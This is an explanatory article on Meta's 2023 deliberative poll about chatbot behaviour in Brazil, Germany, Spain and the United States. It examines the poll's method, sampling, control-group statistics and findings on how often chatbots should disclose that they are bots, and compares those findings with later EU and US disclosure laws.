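# Meta's 2023 Community Forum on generative AI chatbots in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States

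## What the forum was and how it was run

On 28 and 29 October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed on video calls how AI chatbots should behave. These chatbots, such as ChatGPT, answer in ordinary language. They run on generative AI, software that uses patterns found in enormous amounts of data to produce new text, images or sound. Meta, the company behind Facebook and Instagram, sponsored the event, one of the public consultations it calls Community Forums. On the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's page for participants, *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI*, the guiding question was "What principles should guide generative AI's engagement with users?"

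Participants rated 38 proposals on that broad question, each a short statement about what chatbots should or should not do. They took the same survey before and after the discussions.

### The deliberative poll

This design is called a deliberative poll. James Fishkin, who directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, came up with it in 1988, according to the lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* Organisers poll a representative sample of a population. They then give the participants balanced briefing material, bring them together in small groups, let them question experts who disagree with one another, and poll them again. The groups are not asked to reach a consensus, and the results are based on each person's own answers.

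An ordinary survey records what people think when the pollster calls, which may not be much if they have never had reason to study the subject. *Deliberative Polling®*, a flyer the lab published under its earlier name, the Center for Deliberative Democracy, calls such answers "surface impressions" and explains them by "rational ignorance". It makes little sense for someone to spend evenings reading about policy when their opinion will hardly change anything. A deliberative poll gives people time, reading material and others to discuss the subject with, so that they can get beyond those first impressions.

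The forum's results estimate what people would think about a topic if they could consider it under "good conditions" (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026, *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*). If participants become more supportive of a proposal over the weekend, that doesn't predict that the general public will, because most people will never read the briefing.

The method has a long record in government. Fishkin's centre organised more than 50 deliberative polls in person between 1990 and 2017, on subjects including energy policy in Texas and a constitutional change in Mongolia. The lab recommends the method for issues on which the public has little information or has not yet faced the trade-offs, and chatbots fitted that description in 2023. But the value of the second survey depends on the quality of the briefing and questions that came before it, so it matters who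 prepared them.

### From the announcement to the report

Meta had already held two Community Forums in 2022. A pilot on climate misinformation involved 257 people in five countries, according to Meta's overview of the series. In December, more than 6,000 people in 32 countries discussed bullying and harassment in the metaverse, Meta's term for shared virtual worlds. Stanford's partnership with Meta began with the metaverse forum, which is presumably why Stanford researchers call the 2023 event the second Community Forum while others call it the third.

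Meta announced the forum in June 2023 in *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI*, by Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs. Clegg wrote that companies like Meta feed "values" into their models, and that those values should reflect views from across society. He contrasted the forum with the usual surveys of user experience, which ask people for impressions of things they may know little about. Other AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, were running similar experiments that year. According to Democracy Technologies, a publication invited to observe the weekend, Meta was the first private company to start a deliberative poll to collect opinions on its own products.

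The discussions followed in October 2023, and the results came out in April 2024. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), published for Stanford, contains well over a hundred pages of tables and commentary. Meta's governance director, Jennifer Broxmeyer (2024), highlighted the main findings in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* and promised a similar forum in other countries. Meta held that forum in October 2024 with 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

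### Who did what

Several organisations shared the work, and their accounts of who was in charge don't quite match. The Behavioral Insights Team, an applied behavioural research consultancy, writes that it designed and delivered the forum. Chang and colleagues write that the design followed Fishkin's model under the direction of his lab, with the Behavioral Insights Team and Meta as collaborators.

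Meta chose the four countries, all of which have many Meta users, and chose the topics with Stanford. YouGov, a polling firm, recruited the samples. The Behavioral Insights Team wrote educational material for the participants and later analysed a sample of the conversations. An advisory committee vetted the briefing material and provided many of the experts. Stanford's Crowdsourced Democracy Team, led by Ashish Goel, had built the video platform with Fishkin's lab.

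Meta, whose products were at stake, therefore had a say in where the forum took place and what it was about. The committee was the obvious safeguard against slanted briefing material. Chang and colleagues call it distinguished but do not name its members, so outsiders cannot judge how independent it was.

Chang and colleagues ask readers to treat the forum as four independent deliberations, not as one international sample of 1,545 people. YouGov recruited each national sample separately, and participants talked only with others from their own country: 336 Brazilians in Portuguese, 402 Germans in German, 414 Spaniards in Spanish and 393 Americans in English. Stanford had aimed for 200 participants in each country.

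### One participant's weekend

Before the last weekend of October, participants in Spain took a YouGov survey that asked for their views and whether they would like to join a series of online discussions. They then received a 50-page information pack on the idea behind the forum, the basics of how chatbots work and the topics to be discussed. For each proposal, it gave some background and arguments for and against. Videos covering the same material ran during the event for people who had not finished the reading. YouGov also set up a control group, whose members answered the forum's two surveys but read no briefing and joined no discussion.

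The first day was about how chatbots should offer guidance and advice, and the second was about how they should interact with people and help them interact with others. Each day's session lasted about three hours and started in small groups. There were 166 groups of about ten people each, according to *Navigating the Future of AI*, a press release from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses Fishkin's lab.

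No human moderator sat in the room. The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which looks much like any video-conferencing service, ran the conversation by fixed rules. Gelauff and colleagues, who built it, set out those rules in 2026, and some settings may have been different three years earlier, though the observer from Democracy Technologies saw the main ones at work in October 2023. They go roughly like this:

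- A recorded voice introduces the proposal, and the arguments for and against it appear at the side of the screen.
- Everyone's microphone starts out muted. A participant who wants to talk clicks a button and joins a queue that the whole room can see.
- Each turn lasts up to 45 seconds. Anyone can break in for 15 seconds, which is meant for sound problems and urgent questions.
- If nobody has spoken for 20 seconds, everyone gets a written prompt to say something. A person who has kept quiet for about three minutes gets a private one, which may mention an argument the group has neglected.
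- Any participant can call a vote on moving to the next item. It passes if more than half of those who respond agree, with a minimum of two votes in favour. A group that runs 20 per cent over its time has to move on anyway.

The software also transcribes the discussion and flags abusive language for human supervisors to look into. The software does not correct false statements. Fishkin's instructions also tell moderators at in-person events not to correct them, because a moderator who corrects people soon starts to steer them.

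Gelauff and colleagues put the scheduled room time for this forum at 3.8 hours per participant. Divided among 38 proposals, that is six minutes each, enough for eight full turns in a room of ten. Introductions and choosing questions for the experts also had to fit into the 3.8 hours, so a group that got through the whole agenda cannot have heard every member on every proposal.

Participants spent the last 15 minutes in the room on those questions. Each participant could write one. The group ranked the questions, suggested improvements to the wording, and then ranked them again to pick two. The platform combines the rankings using the Borda method, which gives a question more points the higher each person ranks it. A question that most people like fairly well can therefore beat one that a few people love.

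After that, the Spanish participant joined a plenary session, where six experts answered questions that the groups had voted for. According to Meta, the panellists' job was to clarify contested issues, point out new trade-offs and correct misinformation from the small groups. There was no fact-checking in the small groups, so the plenary was a participant's main chance to learn that something she had heard there was wrong. After the weekend, she filled in the second survey.

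### What it was like in the rooms

The observer from Democracy Technologies visited a few rooms. One was discussing a proposal that users, if informed, should be free to use chatbots however they like, including for romantic relationships. After a short pause, the first speaker said they had no problem with it and mentioned *Her*, a film in which a lonely man falls in love with a voice assistant. Another participant found the idea creepy, then added that it might do less harm than prostitution. Several more people asked to speak. The method is meant to encourage roughly this kind of exchange, in which someone states a first reaction and then starts to qualify it while others listen.

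Many participants did not realise that they could end a turn early, so when they finished speaking, the rest of their 45 seconds passed in silence. The observer thought a human moderator would have stepped in. Some people kept their cameras off and contributed nothing while the observer was there, despite repeated prompts from the system. Most participants seemed enthusiastic, but some were confused about why Meta was consulting them and what would happen with the results. Their confusion was reasonable, because Meta had not committed beforehand to any specific follow-up.

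The platform's records also suggest that attendance was patchy. They list 1,602 people assigned to at least one room and a total of 3,243 hours spent in rooms, or about two hours per person, a little over half the scheduled time. Presumably some people came on only one day or left early. Stanford's final count is lower, at 1,545, because it includes only people who completed both surveys. Democracy Technologies wrote of "over 800" participants, a figure that may come from the original target of 200 in each of four countries.

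Participants liked the event. On a scale where 10 meant extremely valuable, they rated the small-group discussions above 8 on average in all four countries. Chang and colleagues write that the event as a whole averaged 8 or higher in every country. The Brazilians were the most positive across the different aspects of the weekend. One of them told the Behavioral Insights Team, "I'd never stopped much before to think about the topic."

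These ratings don't invalidate what the observer saw. They come from people who stayed long enough to answer the closing survey, so they leave out anyone who gave up in annoyance. People can also sit through a lot of silence and still feel that the weekend was worthwhile. It would be more worrying if automated moderation changed the opinions people ended up with, but some evidence suggests it doesn't. Gelauff and colleagues cite an experiment in Finland that randomly assigned people to deliberate face to face with a human moderator, on an ordinary video call with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform without one. Opinions shifted to a similar degree in all three settings. That is reassuring about the software, although the people citing the result built the platform, and the experiment covered different topics.

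### How to read the answers

For most proposals participants gave a number from 0 to 10, where 0 meant strongly oppose, 5 in the middle and 10 strongly support. They could also answer that they did not know. Stanford's tables give the average rating and, next to it, the percentage of people in each camp. Here is how the German participants answered on the proposal from the room above, the one about using chatbots "in any way they like, including romantic relationships":

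| German participants | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose | 50.2% | 50.5% | +0.3 |
| In the middle | 10.9% | 7.7% | −3.2 |
| Favour | 25.7% | 37.2% | +11.5 |
| Do not know | 13.3% | 4.6% | −8.7 |
| Average rating, 0 to 10 | 3.77 | 4.31 | +0.53 |

The favour share, the percentage in the "favour" row, rose by 11.5 points. The number of people in the middle or without an opinion fell, but the number opposed to the proposal did not. These are net figures, so some opponents may well have changed their minds while others took their place. Even after the rise, opponents outnumbered supporters, and the average stayed below 5.

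The share in favour and the average rating can move in opposite directions. German support for making chatbots "predictable and inoffensive by default" rose from 60.9 to 65.5 per cent, while the average rating fell from 6.83 to 6.62. Nearly 10 per cent of the Germans had no opinion on this before the weekend, and about 2 per cent had none after it. The average excludes "do not know" answers, so when people who gave them form an opinion, they can increase the shares both for and against the proposal while lowering the average.

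A few questions used a different answer format. Participants picked one option from a list to say how often a chatbot should tell users that it is a bot. One question about help with relationships had a different statement at each end of the scale, and participants placed themselves somewhere between the two.

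## How opinion was measured and what the figures can show

The averages in those tables come from 1,545 people. They apply to Brazil or Germany as a whole only if the participants resemble the rest of their country. Measuring the weekend's effect on opinion also requires a decent estimate of how the same people would have answered if they had stayed at home. The forum meets the second requirement better than the first, but it has problems with both.

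### From 16,344 interviews to 1,545 participants

YouGov interviewed 16,344 adults in the four countries, recruited from its opt-in panels of people who have signed up to answer its surveys online. A third of them, 5,476 people, expressed interest in the discussions. The organisers invited 3,974 of these to the forum and kept the other 1,502 as a control group. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that people were assigned to the two groups at random.

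| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewed | 4,003 | 4,272 | 3,987 | 4,082 | 16,344 |
| Interested | 1,533 | 1,296 | 1,290 | 1,357 | 5,476 |
| Invited to the forum | 1,061 | 1,005 | 940 | 968 | 3,974 |
| Took part | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 | 1,545 |
| Share of those invited | 31.7% | 40.0% | 44.0% | 40.6% | 38.9% |
| Assigned to control group | 472 | 291 | 350 | 389 | 1,502 |
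| Completed both surveys | 362 | 236 | 272 | 238 | 1,108 |
| Share of those assigned | 76.7% | 81.1% | 77.7% | 61.2% | 73.8% |

The participants make up 9.4 per cent of the people YouGov interviewed. Two thirds of the interviewees had no interest in the discussions, and three fifths of those who were interested and invited did not take part. Some counts vary slightly between tables (399 Germans instead of 402, for instance), but not by enough to affect any result.

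### Whether the results hold for whole countries

YouGov corrected for some of this by weighting, which means counting some people's answers more heavily than others'. If women over 54 make up 20 per cent of a country but only 10 per cent of the sample, each of them counts double. Weighting on several characteristics at once is harder, because correcting the balance of ages can upset the balance of education. YouGov used raking, which adjusts the weights to match the population on one characteristic at a time and repeats the process until the weights settle. It weighted on age combined with gender, and on education. In the United States it also weighted on race, and took its population figures from the 2019 American Community Survey, a large government survey.

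Weighting makes a large difference to some of the figures. Only 26 of the 336 Brazilian participants, or 7.7 per cent, had no more than primary education, but they make up 21.7 per cent in the table that compares participants with the control group, apparently because of the weighting. Each of these 26 people therefore counts as almost three, and their opinions have a big influence on the Brazilian averages.

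Weighting alone does not make the results generalizable to the population of each country, although Chang and colleagues write that these are "weighted results, and therefore, the results are generalizable". Stanford CDDRL called the participants "scientific samples" in its announcement. Weighting can correct the balance of age, gender and education, but not of characteristics that YouGov did not weight on, such as interest in AI. People who volunteer to spend a weekend discussing chatbots are probably more interested in AI than their neighbours.

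The forum's American participants were probably more likely to have used chatbots than American adults as a whole. Before the discussions, 59.5 per cent of them had used "ChatGPT or similar chatbots". Among all American adults, 18 per cent had ever used ChatGPT in July 2023 and 23 per cent had by February 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ use of ChatGPT is ticking up* (2024). Pew recruits its panel from a random sample of home addresses, so nearly every adult has a chance of being in it. The forum's wording is broader, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but that difference seems unlikely to explain a gap of about 40 points.

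This matters mainly in the United States, where users and non-users often had different opinions. In Brazil, Germany and Spain they mostly agreed. Support for humanlike chatbots was about 20 percentage points higher among American users than among non-users. If only one in five American adults had used a chatbot, compared with three in five participants, the sample would overstate national support by about 8 points (20 points times 0.4, the excess share of users). This estimate is rough, and the gap between users and non-users narrowed slightly over the weekend.

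Chang and colleagues check what they call "attitudinal representativeness" by comparing the participants' first ratings with the control group's, and find them largely similar. But both groups came from the same interested third of interviewees. If interested people are keener on chatbots than everyone else, both groups will be too keen by the same amount, and comparing them won't show it. A better test would compare the participants with the 10,868 interviewees who weren't interested, or at least with the 2,429 who were invited but did not take part. Chang and colleagues show neither comparison, although YouGov had interviewed all of these people and some of the necessary answers should exist.

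The ratings are most safely read as the views of people in each country who would be willing to join such a discussion, adjusted to resemble the country's population in age, gender and education. Where support was overwhelming, people unwilling to join would have to hold very different views to overturn the result, but a much smaller difference could overturn a majority of 52 or 55 per cent.

### Subtracting the control group

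The control group was meant to help answer the other question, how the weekend affected participants' opinions. Ciesla, a contributor to the Stanford report, writes in the conference paper *Understanding Participation in Deliberative Polling* that the group was included to "demonstrate that any observed changes post-deliberation were a direct result" of the event.

People's answers can change between two surveys even if nobody discusses anything with them. Something may happen in the news. The first survey itself can also set people thinking about a subject they had never considered, an effect that survey researchers call panel conditioning. The control group went through all of this too, but without the forum. Subtracting its average change from the participants' average change gives the difference in differences:

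effect = (participants after − participants before) − (control group after − control group before)

The largest German result shows how this works and how it can mislead. It concerned a proposal that chatbots should draw primarily on sources from the user's national organisations.

| German ratings, 0 to 10 | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5.32 | 5.80 | +0.479 |
| Control group | 6.02 | 5.49 | −0.53 |
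| Difference in differences | | | +1.009 |

German participants' support for national sources rose by about half a point, while the control group's fell by 0.53. The published effect of 1.009 is the difference between these changes, so the control group's fall accounts for over half of it. The figure measures the forum's effect only if participants' support would also have fallen by 0.53 had they not taken part. That may be true, but the data don't explain why the control group's support fell that autumn.

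The two groups also started 0.7 points apart, so the size of the effect depends on how it is calculated. Comparing only the final ratings puts the participants ahead by 0.31, while accounting for the first survey gives an effect three times as large. The two methods would give similar results if the groups had started out alike.

Subtracting the control group's change from the participants' change can produce a positive effect even when participants' support fell. In Germany, participants' support for letting users use chatbots to help their relationships without telling the other person fell slightly. The control group's support fell more, so the table lists a statistically significant effect in favour of the proposal.

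### Two groups that were not quite alike

Chance alone decided which 3,974 people were invited and which 1,502 were held back as a control group, so these large groups should have been similar in every respect, including those that nobody measured. Once people started dropping out, chance was no longer the only thing separating the groups, because staying in demanded much more of the people invited. They had to give up much of a weekend, and 38.9 per cent did, while 73.8 per cent of the control group filled in another survey. The people left in the participant group are presumably those with more free time and more interest in the subject.

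Difference in differences can correct for some of this. If keen people rate everything half a point higher, that half point is in both surveys and cancels out. But the estimate will be biased if keen people would have changed their minds differently even without the forum, perhaps because they read more about AI between the surveys.

Researchers often deal with unequal drop-out by comparing everyone they invited, including those who never attended, with the whole control group. The forum's organisers could not do this because they sent the second survey only to invitees who had attended. Gelauff and colleagues describe another solution, which Arnesen and colleagues used on the same Stanford platform in Norway. Two groups deliberate on different topics, and each serves as the control group for the other. Everyone compared has therefore agreed to a discussion and attended it.

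The clearest signs of a mismatch between participants and the control group are in Germany, where the two groups differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the event. Chance would account for about two. There were three such differences in Brazil, two in Spain and one in the United States. Chang and colleagues call the German gaps small and point out that the two groups were on the same side of the scale each time. But the gaps range from 0.35 to 1.1 points and the significant effects in Germany range from 0.43 to 1.01, so if the gaps are small, the effects are too.

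In Germany, five of the eight significant effects are on proposals where the two groups had started apart, and all five are toward closing the gap. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern. A group that happens to give unusually high ratings in one survey will tend to give more ordinary ones in the next, whatever happens in between, and that change is then counted as an effect of the event when one group's change is subtracted from the other's. The starting gaps could also reflect a real difference between people who give up their weekend and people who don't, in which case the subtraction is appropriate. The published averages are not enough to tell which explanation is right, so the German effects should be read with more caution than those from the other countries.

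Even a perfect control group would show only the combined effect of the weekend. It would not separate the effects of the briefing, the conversations and the experts from one another, or from the effects of what participants did on their own. Between the two surveys, the share who had used a chatbot rose by 7 to 12 points in each country, so a fair number of people seem to have tried one.

### How many of the changes are likely to be real

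Chang and colleagues calculated a difference in differences for 36 proposals in each of four countries, giving 144 results. Thirty are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level: 7 in Brazil, 8 in Germany, 11 in Spain and 4 in the United States. A result is significant at that level if random variation alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 per cent of the time. About seven of the 144 results would therefore be expected to be significant even if the event had no effect, and Chang and colleagues do not correct for this.

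The 30 significant results are about four times as many as chance would produce, which is good evidence that the forum changed some opinions. But perhaps a fifth or a quarter of them are due to chance, and the table doesn't show which. Two of the 30 are also on the disclosure question, whose average score can't be interpreted on the 0-to-10 scale.

The appendix to the Stanford report marks 13 of the control group's 144 changes as significant, which gives a sense of how easily such results arise.

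Ten of the 30 changes are also significant at the 1 per cent level, where chance alone would produce one or two. Agreement between countries is also a useful guide, since the samples were separate and participants in different countries never met. If the forum had no effect, any given proposal would show a significant change in three or more of the four countries about once in 2,000 tries. Two proposals did so, with the countries moving in the same direction each time. Both are about chatbots using a person's past conversations, and these are the changes one can be most confident about.

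The American results shrink the most when the control group's changes are subtracted. The appendix marks 16 of the 36 before-and-after changes among American participants as significant, but only four remain significant after the subtraction. On some proposals, the control group had also moved in the same direction. Subtraction also makes estimates less precise, because it combines the random variation in both groups. With a few hundred people in each group, hardly any effect below 0.4 points on the 0-to-10 scale reached significance, so a nonsignificant result doesn't rule out an effect.

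Some independent evidence suggests that more than four of the American changes were real. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, recruited 4,088 Americans online and had most of them discuss a policy topic with one of six AI chatbots. About half of the study's 65 policy proposals came from this forum. Support for those proposals tended to move in the same direction in the chatbot conversations as it had among the forum's American participants. People who chatted about travel instead showed no such pattern. The match between the two studies would be unlikely if the forum's changes were all noise.

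Hewitt and colleagues also warn that polls on AI become outdated quickly, because both the facts and people's attitudes can change within a few years. Even a perfectly representative sample would have described opinion only in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out.

### What participants learned

The surveys included five factual questions about chatbots. The briefing material contained all the answers. These are the percentages of participants who got each one right, before and after:

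| Question | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A way of using chatbots | 39.8 → 45.2 | 40.2 → 45.1 | 59.8 → 63.0 | 69.1 → 76.0 |
| Challenges of using chatbots | 23.1 → 26.3 | 30.8 → 43.4 | 33.4 → 46.6 | 51.2 → 63.4 |
| How chatbots work | 38.2 → 36.5 | 43.9 → 49.4 | 40.5 → 46.8 | 29.5 → 37.3 |
| What "hallucinations" are | 25.3 → 32.7 | 39.5 → 60.0 | 29.1 → 45.5 | 34.0 → 49.6 |
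| What data language models train on | 22.9 → 27.3 | 27.7 → 41.3 | 12.9 → 21.2 | 19.5 → 24.4 |

Participants did better on 19 of the 20 comparisons. The biggest gain in every country was on hallucinations, false statements that a chatbot makes up and presents as fact. Averaged over the five questions, the gain was about 11 points in Germany, 9 or 10 in Spain and the United States, and under 4 in Brazil. On questions with a single correct answer, the gains came with fewer "don't know" answers. Chang and colleagues take this to mean that people were mostly learning something new, not necessarily giving up a false belief.

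After the weekend, most participants in every country still could not pick out an accurate definition of how chatbots work, and Brazilians did slightly worse on that question than before. "Informed opinion" in a deliberative poll means the opinion of people who are better informed than they were, and by these measures the improvement was often small. Chang and colleagues also report knowledge results only for participants, not for the control group, so readers cannot tell how much people would have improved simply because the first survey had made them curious.

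Brazilian participants learned the least as measured by this quiz, yet their opinion on one proposal shifted more than any other opinion in the four countries. Learning the kind of facts the quiz covered probably didn't cause that shift. An argument about privacy, for instance, can persuade someone who doesn't know what a language model trains on.

### Opinions that changed places, and opinions that stayed put

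An average can stay the same even when individual opinions change a lot. If Ana rates a proposal 8 and Bruno rates it 4 before the discussion, and afterwards Ana rates it 4 and Bruno 8, each has moved four points but the average is still 6.

Goyal and colleagues looked for this kind of movement, which they call opinion mixing, in the forum's individual answers. They used a statistic called Kendall's tau. It takes every possible pair of people and checks whether the one who gave the higher rating before still gives the higher rating afterwards:

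tau = (pairs that keep their order − pairs that swap) ÷ all pairs

If everyone's rating rises by two points, no pair swaps order and tau is 1, whereas tau is 0 if half the pairs swap. Two people who give the same rating also count as a pair, and a rule that treats both surveys alike breaks the tie.

Across the forum's 44 opinion questions, the median tau was 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for the control group. This means that about 66 of every 100 pairs of participants kept their order, compared with 69 in the control group. Participants changed order more than the control group on 41 of the 44 questions, so the difference is consistent, though small. Almost a third of the control group's pairs swapped places without any discussion, which shows that a single person's ratings are unsteady and that the averages are a better guide.

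Goyal and colleagues interpret the extra mixing as a sign that people were reconsidering their views, not just drifting together towards the middle. That is plausible, but tired participants who filled in the second survey carelessly would also have swapped places more. Careless answers would tend to spread opinions out, though, and opinions on this forum mostly converged. The variance of the ratings, a measure of their spread, fell on 40 of the 44 questions. The median change was a 9.3 per cent drop, compared with 5.8 per cent in the control group. People who started with extreme ratings also moved towards the average somewhat more than their counterparts in the control group.

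Two of the better-known findings in *Beyond Polarization* come largely or wholly from events other than the 2023 forum. The finding that deliberation can drive people apart as well as bring them together rests mainly on Meta's 2022 forum on the metaverse, where disagreement grew on 28 of 71 questions. In 2023 it grew on only four. The finding that arguments move a group more when speakers support them with examples comes from a 2021 event with American students and other participants at 38 colleges. There, the researchers could match what people said in each room to the survey questions, which they could not do cleanly for either of Meta's forums.

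Most of the forum's ratings barely changed, but that does not make them failures. Spanish participants rated the use of globally recognised authorities, such as the World Health Organization, at 7.71 both before and after the weekend. Chang and colleagues ask readers to count such results as considered judgments too, because participants kept their views after hearing the counterarguments.

It is harder to know whether everyone weighed the counterarguments. There were only a few minutes for each proposal, and the data do not show whether someone who answered 8 had defended that view against objections or ticked it out of habit. The change in "no opinion" answers does suggest that people were thinking. Among participants, these fell from 9.2 per cent of all answers on Friday to 5.9 per cent by Sunday night, as some people formed views on proposals, while in the control group they stayed at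 about 8 per cent.

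## When a chatbot should say that it is a bot

People can agree that a chatbot should tell users it is a bot and still disagree about how often. The forum's question was about how often. Participants chose one of four answers or said they did not know, and they split like this, in per cent, before and after the weekend:

| How often should the chatbot tell the user? | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
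|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every time it responds to a question | 28.0 → 26.5 | 19.9 → 11.6 | 21.6 → 6.4 | 33.6 → 19.1 |
| Periodically, for example every few questions | 18.5 → 21.8 | 26.6 → 35.4 | 29.4 → 43.0 | 27.2 → 36.6 |
| The first time the user registers | 37.3 → 43.2 | 47.3 → 49.4 | 39.3 → 44.9 | 30.4 → 38.7 |
| Unnecessary, because users should assume it | 11.9 → 4.0 | 4.2 → 2.6 | 5.2 → 4.6 | 5.5 → 3.3 |
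| Do not know | 4.3 → 4.5 | 2.0 → 0.9 | 4.5 → 1.1 | 3.3 → 2.3 |

By the end of the forum, telling users at registration was the most popular answer in all four countries, though it led by only two points in the United States. No answer won a majority in any country, but this one came close in Germany.

The biggest change was a fall in support for a notice with every answer, by about 15 points in Spain and the United States and 8 in Germany. In Spain, support for periodic reminders rose by almost exactly the same amount. Chang and colleagues write that Americans switched from a notice with every answer to notice at registration, but support for periodic reminders rose slightly more in the United States (9.4 points, compared with 8.3 for notice at registration). These are net changes, so they don't show how individual participants changed their answers.

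Opinion shifted differently in Brazil, where support for a notice with every answer hardly fell but the share of participants who thought notice unnecessary dropped from about one in eight to one in 25.

The Stanford tables don't show why so many people stopped supporting the strictest option, constant notice. This is only a guess, but it may have seemed like the safe choice until people imagined reading the same line under every answer for an hour. Chang and colleagues do not break down the control group's answers to this question, so some of the fall in support might have happened without the forum. Still, the same large shift in separate national samples is unlikely to be due to chance.

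### Once or repeatedly

Two of the four answers involve telling people more than once that they are talking to a bot. Their combined share ended at 47.0 per cent in Germany, 48.3 in Brazil, 49.4 in Spain and 55.7 in the United States. It had changed by less than two points in the first three countries and fallen by five in the United States. So most of the change over the weekend was in how often people who wanted reminders thought they should appear.

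If Americans had been asked to choose between one notice at registration and repeated notices, repeated notices would probably have won by 56 to 39 per cent, which the most popular answer alone doesn't show. This assumes that people who wanted a notice with every answer would prefer occasional reminders to a single notice. In Brazil, Germany and Spain, the two sides were within about five points of each other. With samples of around 400, a share near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about five points either way, and weighting makes it wider, so the results in those countries don't show a clear winner.

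In each country, between 91 and 96 per cent of participants ended up choosing some form of disclosure. This probably overstates support slightly, because participants were asked how often users should be informed, which presupposes that they should be. Someone who didn't much care could choose notice at registration as the least bothersome option. But the Behavioral Insights Team found widespread agreement in the conversations it analysed that users should know when they are dealing with a chatbot. Several other proposals made notice a condition, for example for human-like design or for using past conversations.

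### Why the average score misleads

Chang and colleagues also give an average score for this question, listed with the ratings of 35 other proposals and worded simply as a statement that the chatbot should let users know they are dealing with a bot. The American participants' average before the discussions was 2.18, on what Chang and colleagues describe as a 0-to-10 scale. On that scale, 2.18 would mean that the Americans strongly opposed disclosure, but 91 per cent of the same people had chosen some form of it.

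The score makes sense if each answer had a code, from 1 for a notice with every response to 4 for "unnecessary", with 5 for "do not know". For the Americans before the weekend, the calculation goes like this:

| Answer | Code | Share | Code × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every time | 1 | 0.336 | 0.336 |
| Periodically | 2 | 0.272 | 0.544 |
| At registration | 3 | 0.304 | 0.912 |
| Unnecessary | 4 | 0.055 | 0.220 |
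| Do not know | 5 | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Average | | | 2.177 |

That rounds to 2.18. The same coding reproduces all eight of the participants' averages, before and after in each of the four countries, to within rounding. Leaving out the "do not know" answers would give an American average of 2.08, which does not match. The coding is inferred from the arithmetic, but eight matches are unlikely to be a coincidence.

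If the coding is right, a higher score means a preference for less disclosure, the reverse of what the statement beside it suggests. It can also mean more indecision, because "do not know" is coded one point further from constant notice than "unnecessary" is.

This matters for two of the forum's 30 statistically significant effects. The difference in differences for this question is +0.193 in Spain and +0.204 in the United States. If anything, these positive figures suggest a shift towards less frequent disclosure, although anyone reading down the table would take them as growing support for it. They don't establish that shift, because the score also counts "do not know" answers. If five people in every hundred switched from "every time" to "do not know", the score would rise by 0.20, about the size of the American effect, even if nobody had come to prefer rarer notices.

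The Spanish control group's average fell by 0.10, which accounts for about half of the published effect. Its members may have come to want more frequent notices, or fewer of them may have been undecided in the second survey. The American control group started 0.39 points above the participants, perhaps only because it had more undecided people in it. Only the shares for each answer could show which explanation is right in either country.

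The shares are available for participants, so their average can be recalculated without the undecided. It then rises from 2.29 to 2.48 in Spain and from 2.08 to 2.27 in the United States. Participants with an opinion did move towards less frequent notice, as the first table suggests. The percentages are still a better guide, because even this average arbitrarily treats the step from "every time" to "periodically" as equal to the step from "at registration" to "unnecessary".

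### What the law now requires

Germany and Spain now come under the European Union's AI Act, and New York and California have their own laws on companion chatbots, which people talk to for company. None of these laws applied when the forum's participants answered in October 2023.

| | Notice at the start | Later reminders |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious that the user faces an AI | No fixed interval |
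| New York, AI companions | Yes, but no more than once a day | At least every three hours, for all users |
| California, companion chatbots | For known minors, and for others if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person | At least every three hours, for known minors |

*Article 50*, the European Commission's official online text of that part of the EU's AI Act, requires companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The information must be clear and must arrive no later than the first interaction. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that break it can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

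EU law does not specify how often a chatbot must say that it is a bot. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) address this, but they are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. In the Commission's view, one prominent notice before a person's first interaction will usually be enough. Periodic reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier situations, such as when the user is a child, when the chatbot gives financial or health advice, or when people may become attached to an AI companion. A chatbot must also say that it is a bot when someone asks.

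Notice at registration, the forum's most popular answer, might satisfy this duty for ordinary chatbots if it is prominent and not buried in the terms and conditions. But the Commission also writes that people should get the information at least once at the start of an interactive session, which sounds like more than once per account. The duty also covers each new person who uses the system, so if a mother registers and later hands her phone to her son, a notice that only she saw does not inform him.

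The "unnecessary" option resembles the Act's exception for obvious cases, where a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person would realise they were dealing with an AI. The European Commission reads this exception narrowly, arguing that people who know chatbots exist may still not recognise one when they encounter it. The exception can cover a coding assistant available only to professional developers, but not a helpdesk chatbot whose replies customers may take for a human's.

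None of these laws requires a visible notice with every answer. The AI Act does require companies, with some exceptions, to mark AI-generated content, including text, in a form that software can detect. But users may never see these marks, and the Commission does not accept them alone as a way of telling people that they are interacting with an AI.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) requires the operator of an AI companion to tell users at the start of an interaction, and at least every three hours while it continues, that they are not communicating with a human. The opening notice need not appear more than once a day. Public.Law's copy of the provision, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), gives the law's starting date as 5 November 2025.

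California came close to the same rule. An earlier version of its bill, SB 243, would have required a notice at the start and every three hours for all users, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted version, the California Legislature's *CA SB243*, keeps the three-hour reminder only for users whom the operator knows to be minors, and the reminder must also tell them to take a break. Everyone else is entitled to a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. California has since passed more laws to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

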